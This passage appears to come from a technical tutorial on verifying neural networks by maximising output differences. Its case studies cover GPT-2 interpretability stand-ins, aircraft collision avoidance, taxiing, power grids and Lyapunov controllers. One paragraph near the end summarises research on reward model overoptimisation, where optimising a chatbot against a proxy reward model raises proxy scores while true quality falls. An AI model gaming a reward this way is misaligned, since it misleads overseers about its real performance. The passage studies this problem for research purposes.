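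To interpret a larger model, researchers usually train a simpler stand-in for part of it, with neurons that respond to recognisable topics, and interpret the stand-in instead. Ladner and Althoff treated the question of how far the two can differ as an output-maximisation problem. They connected a layer of the language model and its stand-in to the same input, subtracted one output from the other, and looked for the largest difference over all the permitted rewordings. Attacks gave lower bounds on this difference, and a binary search over yes/no queries gave upper bounds.

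On GPT-2, the verifier could usually prove that the stand-in for an early layer was off by less than 1 in every number, about as much as rewording changed the model's own numbers at that point. The proved bounds were larger for later layers, arguably too large for the interpretation to mean much. The differences that attacks found grew as well, so loose bounds weren't the explanation. Training the stand-in for one layer with the verifier in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%. Even then, of the 20 features most active for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 under every permitted rewording. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since its predicted next word changed for 21% of the sentences when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

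These bounds treat each layer separately. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of sentences through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff ran reworded sentences through the model and enclosed the values that reached each layer in a convex set. Each layer's guarantee covers only that set, and a rewording they didn't run could produce values outside it.

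## Case studies: aircraft collision avoidance and taxiing

The ACAS Xu networks, which solver developers often use as a test case, come from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks replaced a lookup table of advice. According to Katz and colleagues, the table took up 2 GB, while the networks need less than 3 MB.

### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

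Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine chosen times, from 0 to 100 seconds, and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs, and produces five scores.

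One score is for "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. The others are for weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong ones, at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters before the networks were developed. Katz and colleagues argue that such testing isn't enough for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points.

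### One property as a maximisation

The fifth of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues defined concerns an intruder that is close and approaching from the left. The set X of encounters is a box:

- The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, at an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians (11 to 23 degrees) to the left.
- Its heading is within 0.005 radians of the exact opposite of the aircraft's own.
- The aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 400.

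The network must advise a strong right turn throughout this box. Write s(x) for the score of "strong right" and sⱼ(x) for the score of another advisory j. For each of the four other advisories, we solve

maximise s(x) − sⱼ(x) subject to x ∈ X.

The lowest score wins, so the property holds if all four maxima are negative.

The sizes of the maxima measure how safe the answer is. Suppose they were −40, −12, −25 and −90. "Strong right" would then win by at least 12 points everywhere in the box, and every score could be off by almost 6 points without changing the advice. Katz and colleagues proved that the property holds, which shows that the maxima are all negative but not how large the margin is.

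The size of such a margin depends on the units, because the competition's versions of the networks use rescaled inputs and scores. MathWorks' worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, lists the constants. The raw score is the rescaled score multiplied by 373.95, plus 7.52. The 7.52 cancels when we subtract one score from another, so a margin of 12 raw points is only 0.032 in the rescaled network.

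The first two properties apply when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away. The constants also explain this odd threshold, which is exactly 0.6 in rescaled units.

### What a violation means

These are all ten properties, with the results from 2017:

| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
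| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never scores worst | Held on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Held on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | Never "clear of conflict" | Held on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Held on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Held on 1 |
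| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | Held on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Held on 1 |

The first property limits only one score, but the advice depends on which score is lowest, so a network could satisfy the property and still advise a needless turn.

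Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the property didn't describe what the designers wanted. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft was already turning, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 exposed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

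The 2026 competition ran the first four properties on all 45 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the property held in 139 of the 186 instances and was violated in the other 47. The 2017 experiments had settled 166 of these instances and found 36 violations. If those answers were right, 11 of the remaining 20 instances are violations too.

Six of the 20 are cases that Katz and colleagues deliberately left out. They didn't test properties 3 and 4 on the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft had at least 60 seconds before losing vertical separation. With that much time, "clear of conflict" may be good advice even when the intruder is straight ahead, so the 47 violations may not all be dangerous faults.

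Katz and colleagues also looked for the smallest input change that would alter the advisory, using one network and five arbitrary inputs. For three of the inputs, no change of up to 0.1 altered it. For the other two, the smallest change that did was between 0.025 and 0.05. These units are presumably rescaled, since a tenth of a foot would be a trivial change in distance. If so, a change of 0.025 allows errors of about 1,500 feet in distance, 9 degrees in each angle and 30 feet per second in each speed, all at once. Real sensors are unlikely to have errors in those proportions, so setting a separate limit for each input, based on the sensor's specifications, would give a more useful answer.

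### Comparing two copies or two networks

Two other tests in the 2026 competition, with 50 instances each, used pairs of ACAS Xu networks. One checked monotonicity, meaning that an output only ever moves in one direction as an input rises. The other checked whether two networks of the same design agree. The organisers published their report before receiving written descriptions of these tests, so it doesn't specify which inputs and scores the tests used, but both kinds of property have a standard form.

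For monotonicity, let x and x′ be two encounters in X that are identical except for input i, which is at least as large in x′. A score s is non-increasing in that input if

s(x′) ≤ s(x) for every such pair.

Distance is a natural choice for input i. If both aircraft fly straight, doubling the distance between them at the same angles and speeds also doubles the distance by which they will miss each other. The score for "clear of conflict", where a lower score is better, should therefore not rise as the distance grows.

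We can check this property by maximising s(x′) − s(x) over all such pairs. The maximum is never below zero, because x′ can equal x. The property holds exactly when the maximum is zero. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) for x from −1 to 3, the output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, so the maximum is 1 and f is not non-increasing.

The size of a violation matters more for monotonicity than for most properties. Training rarely produces a perfectly monotonic function, so a yes/no test may fail because of a rise of a hundredth of a point. An engineer would want to know whether the largest rise is that small or big enough to change the advisory.

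For agreement, let sⱼ and tⱼ be the scores that two networks give advisory j. They agree to within ε if

|sⱼ(x) − tⱼ(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X and every advisory j.

The smallest ε for which this holds is again a maximum, the largest difference between the two networks' scores. This bound can be combined with the margin from the previous property. If "strong right" is the first network's best-scoring advisory by at least 12 points throughout the box, and the second network's scores are always within 5 points of the first's, then the second network must also output "strong right". A developer who has retrained or compressed a network could reuse the old proof this way.

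Until recently, the standard language for verification problems could describe only one network with one input and one output. To verify a property involving two networks, engineers had to merge them into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that engineers therefore verified a different file from the one they deployed, and that the solver couldn't reuse results from one copy on the other. The new version of the language has one declaration for two uses of the same network, which suits monotonicity, and another for two networks with the same structure but different weights, which suits agreement.

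Pairs of networks are harder to analyze than single networks because they have twice as many ReLUs, 600 here. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove a property involving two copies of a network only when the network was small. In 2026, α,β-CROWN earned the full score on both ACAS Xu tests, but this means only that no other program did better.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Under property 3, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft from 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or faster, so they are less than a second apart. Even if the aircraft began a strong turn at once, it would move only about 22 feet sideways before they met. A proof of property 3 therefore rules out an absurd output, but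 it doesn't show that the aircraft avoids a collision, because that requires the advice to be good many seconds earlier and to stay good.

A poor advisory also affects the next one, because it changes where the aircraft is and determines which of the 45 networks the system uses.

A closed-loop analysis follows the network and the aircraft together:

1. Start with a set of possible encounters.
2. Bound the network's scores over the set to find every advisory it might issue.
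3. For each of these advisories, compute a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in at the next decision.
4. Repeat until the encounter is over or one of the sets reaches the collision zone.

Step 2 consists of output-maximisation problems like the ones above. If none of the computed sets touches the collision zone, no collision can happen in the model. If one does, the danger may be real, or the bound may just be loose.

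*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a yearly comparison of programs that do this kind of analysis. One of its twelve problems is VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has three inputs (the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two are no longer horizontally separated) and five layers of 20 ReLUs. The system gives new advice every second. It must prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

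Simplifying assumptions make the problem manageable. The aircraft keeps a constant horizontal speed and the intruder flies towards it on a constant horizontal course, so the horizontal motion can be described by the time left until they meet horizontally. The networks also receive the exact state, without sensor error. A proof under these assumptions wouldn't cover an intruder that climbs or errors in its measured altitude.

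When the advice is "clear of conflict", the model lets the pilot accelerate upwards or downwards at an eighth of gravity, or not at all. With three choices each second, there are 59,049 possible sequences in ten seconds. A pilot who starts in level flight and keeps accelerating in the same direction could end up about 200 feet higher or lower, which is twice the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. The analysis has to bound the networks over this full range of altitudes, so tight bounds at a single point aren't much help.

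Simple errors can also arise in translating between a network and the real world. The competition report gives the climb rates in the advisories as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second. This is presumably a slip for feet per minute, since 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. A solver would accept either unit, but with the wrong one its proof would be mathematically valid and not apply to the real aircraft.

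Katz and colleagues suggested another way to connect the network to the system. Other researchers had analysed a table-based version of the controller, looking for regions of encounters from which no collision can occur. If a solver could prove that the networks give suitable advice throughout such a region, the earlier safety argument might also apply to the networks.

### TinyTaxiNet and the largest error in position

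The TinyTaxiNet networks take as input a camera image reduced to 16 by 8 pixels. In 2021, Strong and colleagues computed the largest distance from the taxiway's centre line that these networks could output. Finding the smallest value too, and subtracting the true position from both, gives the range of possible errors.

A simplified controller shows how to use this range. Let p be the aircraft's true distance to the right of the centre line (negative if it is to the left) and e the error in the estimate. Suppose that at each step the controller removes a fraction k of the distance it believes it has to correct, where k is between 0 and 1. Then

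new p = p − k(p + e) = (1 − k)p − ke.

If the error never exceeds E in either direction, then

|new p| ≤ (1 − k)|p| + kE.

The aircraft therefore ends up no further than about E from the centre line, wherever it starts. With k = 0.2 and E = 0.5 metres, an aircraft that starts 2 metres away is within 0.67 metres after ten steps. The limit cannot be made smaller, because a constant error of −E would keep the aircraft at a distance of E. If the taxiway leaves 3 metres to spare, a largest error of 0.5 metres is harmless, but one of 5 metres could take the aircraft beyond that margin.

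Real aircraft also have a heading and take time to respond, so the actual calculation is more complicated. A bigger difficulty is that the argument requires a value of E that holds for every image the camera might take on the way, but each maximum from the 2021 experiments applies only to small changes to one image.

### Whether a box of pixel changes contains the real failures

A box around an image lets every pixel change independently by a small amount, which is a reasonable model of electronic noise. But a shadow across the taxiway darkens many neighbouring pixels together, perhaps by 40% of the brightness range, so it falls outside a box that allows changes of up to 5%. Widening the box to 40% would include the shadow, but also a vast number of images that no camera would ever take. The largest error over that box would probably be too large to be useful.

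Camera movement has the same problem. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, uses networks that recognise objects indoors. Its designers moved a simulated camera slightly, recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and used these as the sides of the box. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and the camera on a taxiing aircraft shakes far more. The box has 5,376 dimensions while the movement has only one, so the camera could produce almost none of the images in the box.

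Another approach puts an image generator in front of the controller, as in the ZoPE test described earlier, and searches over the causes of a change instead of the pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* introduced a taxiing network of this kind, which Ladner and colleagues describe as part of a benchmark called LinearizeNN. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A bound over a box of these inputs covers every image the generator produces from them, including images that differ from each other by far more than 5% per pixel. It also covers a range of positions instead of a single image, as the controller argument requires.

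With four inputs, splitting the input box is practical again, and nine programs settled all 60 instances of the benchmark. The weak point is now the generator, which may not be able to produce a wet taxiway if its training images included none. In that case, the guarantee won't apply on a rainy day. Some of the images it generates may also be unrealistic, which makes the bound conservative but still valid.

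LinearizeNN was designed to help with closed-loop analysis too. Its authors had replaced the controller with a set of simple linear formulas, each for one region of the inputs, plus an allowance for error. The formulas are much easier to combine with the equations of motion than a network is. The replacement is valid if

Ax + b + u₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u₂ for every x in the region,

where Ax + b is the linear formula and u₁ and u₂ are the limits on the error. This held in 59 of the 60 instances. In the other one, the allowance was too small, so a safety argument that relied on it would have a hole.

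An optimiser could repair the band directly by computing the maximum and minimum of f(x) − (Ax + b) over the region. The maximum is the smallest valid u₂ and the minimum is the largest valid u₁, so together they give the narrowest correct band without guessing limits and checking them. The benchmark already includes the extra connections this requires, which carry the inputs directly to the output so that the network itself computes the difference.

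### Evidence for aviation authorities

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, has contributed benchmarks to the competition partly to show researchers what the industry needs. In describing one of them, the company says that new products based on machine learning need high-assurance design and verification methods for certification authorities to approve them. It calls assessing a trained model's correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing the absence of "unintended functionalities". It cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a technical report it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in April 2023.

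The benchmark shows what such evidence could look like. Its three networks estimate how much useful life an aircraft component has left, using a series of sensor readings. Maintenance staff could use the estimate to replace parts when they need replacing instead of on a fixed schedule, and pilots could see it in flight. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
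- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then rules: when the readings are in certain ranges, the estimate is in an expected range.

Seven programs settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Computing the proofs is no longer the obstacle for these networks, which have 400 to 800 inputs. But the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near points picked at random from a test set. A proof at each point is stronger than a test there, but the points are still a sample. Only the if-then rules cover ranges that an engineer chose for their meaning.

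Proofs and simulated encounters complement each other. A simulation includes the sensors, the aircraft and the sequence of decisions, but only some encounters can be simulated. A proof covers every input in a region, though usually for a single decision and with a simplified model of the sensor readings. An authority that accepted a proof in place of some tests would still need evidence that the region contains the situations the aircraft will meet.

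Image networks of a realistic size are much further from this standard. Another Collins Aerospace benchmark in the 2026 competition has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, more than 9,000 times as many inputs as TinyTaxiNet. The benchmark has six instances, and the organisers allowed an average of an hour for each.

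## Case studies: power grids, feedback controllers and learned objectives

The ACAS Xu networks choose one of five advisories, but other networks set continuous quantities, such as the output of a power station or the thrust of a rotor. Small errors in these quantities are unavoidable, so engineers need to know how large the largest can be.

### Checking generator settings over all demands

Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without exceeding the limits of any line or generator. A neural network trained on solved examples can predict these settings about a hundred times faster than a conventional solver, but its predictions are not guaranteed to stay within those limits.

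Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used mixed-integer programming to find the worst violation. The network's inputs are the demands at different points in the grid, and each can vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum, so the permitted inputs form a box. For a generator with predicted output p and limits p_min and p_max, the violation is

v = max(p − p_max, p_min − p, 0).

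The study used the DC approximation, a standard simplification that treats voltage levels as constant. The approximation makes the flow on each line a linear function of generation and demand, so a MIP solver can also maximise line overloads.

The network predicts the output of every generator except one, which has to supply whatever demand the others leave unmet. Prediction errors can add up at that generator, so if ten predictions are each 3 MW too low, it must produce an extra 30 MW. This generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks tested.

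Venzke and colleagues trained five networks for each of seven grids. Every network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The table shows the average worst violation in MW, first among the 100,000 demands in the data and then as found by the MIP solver. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

| Buses | Maximum demand | Generators: data | Generators: MIP | Lines: data | Lines: MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
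| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On average, the worst case the MIP solver found was 6.7 times the worst in the data. The average falls to 4.6 without the line overloads on the 118-bus grid, which had a ratio of 32.7. The calculations took about five minutes per network on a laptop, including tightening the bounds.

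Random sampling misses these cases partly because independent demands average out. If the 118-bus grid's 99 loads were equally large and each varied independently between 60% and 100%, their total would nearly always be between 76% and 84% of the maximum. The data would then include almost no examples of demand being high everywhere or low everywhere. The worst cases the solver found were at the edges of the range of demands. On the three grids where Venzke and colleagues tested this, narrowing the range to 68–92% cut every worst-case figure by more than 80%. An engineer can therefore get a better guarantee by training a network on a wider range of demands than it will meet in use.

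However, the MIP figures are not quite proofs. To make the problem smaller, Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of about 56% of the ReLUs, those that were always active or always inactive in the data. A neuron that is inactive for 100,000 typical demands might still become active for an extreme one. The MIP would then either leave out that demand or compute the wrong output for it, so the true maximum could be higher. MIPVerify avoids this by fixing a ReLU only when its bounds L and U prove that it cannot switch.

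### Larger grids and the full equations

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), training the network with a penalty for exceeding generator limits cut the worst violation of those limits, as computed by MIP, by at least 25%.

Real grids use alternating current (AC), for which power flows depend on products of voltages and the DC approximation is only rough. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of network for this problem. One predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the voltages and line flows. The solver repeats its calculation until the values settle, and bound propagation cannot pass through such a loop, so only the generator limits can be verified. The other kind predicts the voltage at every bus. Fixed formulas then give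 all the other quantities, so every limit can be verified.

Giraud and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one with an added penalty on the worst-case violations that CROWN computed. They then used bisection with α,β-CROWN to prove an upper bound on each version's worst violation. The table shows the voltage-predicting networks' results for the limits on generators' active power (the power that does useful work). A unit is usually 100 MW in these test grids.

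| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in test data | Ordinary training: proved bound | With penalty: worst in test data | With penalty: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

For the 793-bus grid, the true worst-case violation is between 0.75 and 3,820 units with ordinary training and between 0.76 and 4.66 with the penalty. The bound of 3,820 units equals 382,000 MW, about 29 times the largest grid's total demand, which is far too loose to be useful. The penalty lowered this bound but hardly changed the worst violation in the test data, so most of the improvement may come from the network being easier to bound rather than safer. These figures don't show which network behaves better, but only the one trained with the penalty has a guarantee that an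 engineer could use.

The bisection method also hides how loose the bounds are. Whenever α,β-CROWN timed out, the program raised the lower end of the interval as if it had found a violation. The upper end is still a valid bound, because the program lowers it only after a proof. But the interval can become very narrow while the true maximum lies far below it. Timeouts were likely, since each complete search had only 100 or 300 seconds.

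Operators can cap a generator setting at its limit, although other generators must then make up the difference. Voltages and line flows follow from the settings and the physics, so operators can't cap them in the same way, and proofs about them matter more. On the 57-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that the network trained with the penalty never overloads a line for any demand in the box. On the 793-bus grid, they could prove only that no voltage goes beyond its limits by more than 35% of its normal value, which is too much for real use.

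A grid has thousands of limits, and checking each one separately is slow. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) handles them together by adding ReLU layers that compute the largest violation. ReLUs can compute the maximum of two numbers, and repeating the step gives the maximum of many. A power-flow benchmark in the 2026 verification competition also builds the violation formulas into the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, these formulas include sines and cosines, so a solver limited to ReLUs can't handle them exactly.

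A network can predict that a power grid is within its limits when it is not, and an operator who checked only the prediction would miss the error. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searches for such errors by including the true power-flow equations alongside the network. It looks for inputs where the predicted value respects a limit but the true value breaks it by at least a chosen margin.

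*Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) found that networks with almost ten times fewer neurons per layer than usual were still competitive at respecting the grid's operating limits. These smaller networks should be easier to verify because branch and bound has fewer ReLUs to split.

### Lyapunov functions as a maximisation problem

A feedback controller's output affects the next input it receives. Engineers usually want to know whether the whole system settles at a target state, such as hovering in place for a drone. Simulating the system for an hour can't show what happens later, but a Lyapunov function can show that the system settles over all future time, using a condition on a single step.

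A Lyapunov function V assigns each state of the system a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. V must fall at every step until the system reaches the target, like the energy of a swinging pendulum, which friction reduces until the pendulum stops. If V falls by at least 10% per step, it is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the controller is running. To check the condition over a region X, we solve

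maximise V(g(x)) − V(x) subject to x ∈ X.

If the maximum is negative, V falls from every state in X.

Here is an example with one state variable, x, whose target is 0. Without control, x grows by 20% at each step. The controller adds a push u, so the next state is 1.2x + u. The push is proportional to the distance from the target but can't exceed 1.4 in either direction:

u(x) = 1.4 − 0.7·ReLU(x + 2) + 0.7·ReLU(x − 2).

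For V we use the distance from the target, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Everything is then piecewise linear, so a MIP solver can find the exact maximum. For positive x (negative x gives the same results with the signs reversed):

| State | Next state | Change in V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.5x | −0.5x |
| Above 2 | 1.2x − 1.4 | 0.2x − 1.4 |

For all states between 0.1 and 6 from the target, the maximum change in V is −0.05, at a distance of 0.1, so V always falls there. If we extend the region to 8, the maximum becomes 0.2. Beyond a distance of 7, the controller is too weak and the state moves away from the target.

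The size of the maximum also shows how much error in the model we can tolerate. Suppose the real next state can differ from the predicted one by up to 0.04. V can then be at most 0.04 higher than predicted, so it still falls by at least 0.01 from every state whose distance from the target is between 0.1 and 6. If the error can reach 0.06, the proof fails close to the target but still works for distances between 0.12 and 6.

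### Why the target needs separate care

When the system is at its target it should stay there, so V doesn't change. The maximum change in V over any region that contains the target is therefore at least zero. Near the target the change is negative but tiny, so even a slightly loose upper bound on it will be positive. A program that splits the input box can settle the boxes away from the target but may keep splitting the box that contains the target forever.

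Li and colleagues describe two ways around this in their 2026 control tutorial. One is to have the verifier accept a small increase in V, say up to 0.000001. The other is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and prove that the system enters it and never leaves. In the example, a state within 0.1 of the target moves to within 0.05, so it stays in the neighbourhood. No ReLU switches there, so the controller is linear and engineers can use standard methods for linear systems to prove that the system reaches the target.

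A system with two or more state variables can also leave the box while V is falling, and the proof doesn't cover what happens after that. Li and colleagues solve this by considering only the states in the box where V is at most a limit ρ. From each of these states, they require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ and the next state to be inside the box. V is then also at most ρ at the next state, so the same argument applies at every later step. This restriction adds the constraint V(x) ≤ ρ to the maximisation problem. It also makes the proof easier, because V doesn't have to fall in the corners of the box.

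Disturbances such as wind fit into the same argument. If a disturbance can add at most v to V at each step, then

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state) + v.

With κ = 0.1 and v = 0.02, V falls towards 0.2 or below. The drone may never hover perfectly still, but it stays in a known region around the target. The tutorial also covers barrier functions, which engineers use to prove that a system never leaves a safe set, whether or not it settles.

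### From mixed-integer programming to bound propagation

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used mixed-integer programming to check the Lyapunov condition for an inverted pendulum (two state variables), a drone model that moves in a vertical plane (six) and one that moves in three dimensions (twelve). The controller, the Lyapunov function and the model of the robot's motion were all neural networks. When the solver found a state from which the Lyapunov function didn't decrease, they used that state to improve the controller and the Lyapunov function, then checked again.

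In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) replaced the MIP solver with branch and bound and fast bound propagation on GPUs. They used quick attacks to search for failures during training and left the proof until the end. Their method also works when the controller can't measure the full state and a second network estimates it from sensor readings.

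The 2026 verification competition included a Lyapunov benchmark for the drone that moves in a vertical plane. Ladner and colleagues explain that its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that ReLUs are the only nonlinear parts. Each property covers a ring of states where V lies between two positive values, which excludes the target. The resulting proofs apply to the network's version of the drone. To extend them to the real equations, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the network and the equations and check that V falls by enough to offset it, as in the example above.

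### The ARCH closed-loop competition

Engineers who don't have a Lyapunov function can bound the reachable states step by step, as in the VerticalCAS analysis, but errors in these bounds build up. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs −0.5x, and the next state is the sum of the two, 0.5x. The true range then halves at every step. But a program that stores only the ranges, [−1, 1] for x and [−0.5, 0.5] for the output, adds them and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps its range is more than 57 times as wide as at the start, although the true range has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original width. If the program instead keeps the linear formula −0.5x, it gets the exact answer.

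The programs in the 2026 ARCH competition are designed to preserve these connections. Sasaki and colleagues report on four of these programs: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the controller with polynomial descriptions of the system's motion. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which generalise the zonotopes in ZoPE and can have curved sides. For this competition, immrax treated every controller as if it reacted continuously, but the problems specify controllers that update their output at fixed intervals. Its proofs therefore apply to slightly different systems. The organisers don't rank the programs, because the choice of problems may favour some of them.

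One of the twelve problems involves a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, travelling about 2 metres per second faster than the controlled car, and then brakes. The controlled car must keep a safe distance for five seconds, during which the controller makes 50 decisions. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at its starting speed.

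This requirement is weaker than it sounds. By the equations in the report, braking shortens the distance the lead car travels in the five seconds by about 21 metres, while its higher starting speed widens the gap by at least 9 metres. If the controlled car held its speed, it would still be at least 67 metres behind. A proof therefore shows that the controller doesn't accelerate dangerously towards the lead car, but not that it would brake in time if the lead car kept slowing down.

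The sets of starting states are also small. In one problem, a simple vehicle must reach a target within ten seconds. It starts more than ten units away, and each starting coordinate varies by only 0.05. A Lyapunov proof can cover a much larger region and all future time, but someone has to find a suitable V first. Reachability programs don't require a V, and they can check deadlines such as this ten-second limit.

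### When a network is the thing being maximised

The examples so far use the maximum to find how badly a network can fail. Engineers also use networks as objectives. They use a network to predict the cost of a plan, the yield of a chemical process or the reward for an action, then look for the input with the best predicted value. Liu and colleagues list process engineering, vehicle routing and scheduling among the uses of these networks. Lastruccio and colleagues note that software packages can now automatically turn a trained network into constraints for a solver.

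The input with the best prediction may be one where the network is wrong. Suppose a thousand designs all have a true value of 0, and the network's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 3.2, all of it error. With only ten designs, it would be about 1.5, so searching more designs raises the highest prediction without finding a better design.

To see what exact optimisation contributes, let f be the true objective and f̂ the network's prediction. Let x* be the truly best input and x̂ the input that a search returns. Suppose the prediction at x̂ is within s of the highest possible prediction. Then f̂(x*) is at most f̂(x̂) + s, so

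f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)] + s.

The left side is what we lose by choosing x̂. On the right, the bracketed terms are the network's errors at the two inputs, and s is the shortfall of the search. An exact optimiser makes s zero, so any remaining loss comes from the network's errors. If the network's error never exceeds ε, the loss is at most 2ε. This guarantee needs a limit on the error at the best input and at the one chosen, which accuracy on test data doesn't provide because it measures the average error on typical inputs.

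Venzke and colleagues also used their MIP to find how far a network's generator settings can be from the cheapest ones. The cheapest settings solve a linear program, whose optimality conditions can be written as linear constraints with extra 0-or-1 variables. A single MIP can therefore include both the network and these conditions, and maximise the distance between the two sets of settings. On the 118-bus grid, the largest error in the data was 35% of a generator's operating range, but the solver found one of 266%. This calculation is harder than finding the worst violation, and the solver couldn't finish within three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

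In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how such errors grow under stronger optimisation. They worked with reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges. They used one large reward model as the standard of truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised the chatbot's answers for the smaller models' scores. With more optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A weak search would have stopped before the fall and made the smaller models look reliable. These language models are far too large for exact optimisers, but the same thing can happen with a network small enough to maximise exactly.

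For a small network, engineers can find the input that gives the exact maximum output, then measure the true value at that input with an experiment or a detailed simulation. If the prediction is much too high, they can add the input to the training data and repeat. One such test can reveal a failure that thousands of typical examples miss. A close match is weaker evidence, because the network's prediction may be too low for another input whose true value is higher.

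### Staying close to the data

Restricting the search to inputs similar to the training data can also help. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) do this in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* by allowing only weighted averages of the training inputs:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1.

These constraints are linear, so a MIP solver can handle them. They exclude combinations outside the range of the data, such as a very high temperature with a very high pressure if no example comes close to having both. But they don't exclude gaps within that range. If all the training inputs lie on a circle, the constraints still allow its centre, which is an average of the inputs but isn't near any of them.

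An input-convex network also offers protection when we minimise its output, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. That minimum can still be in the wrong place, especially near the edge of the data.

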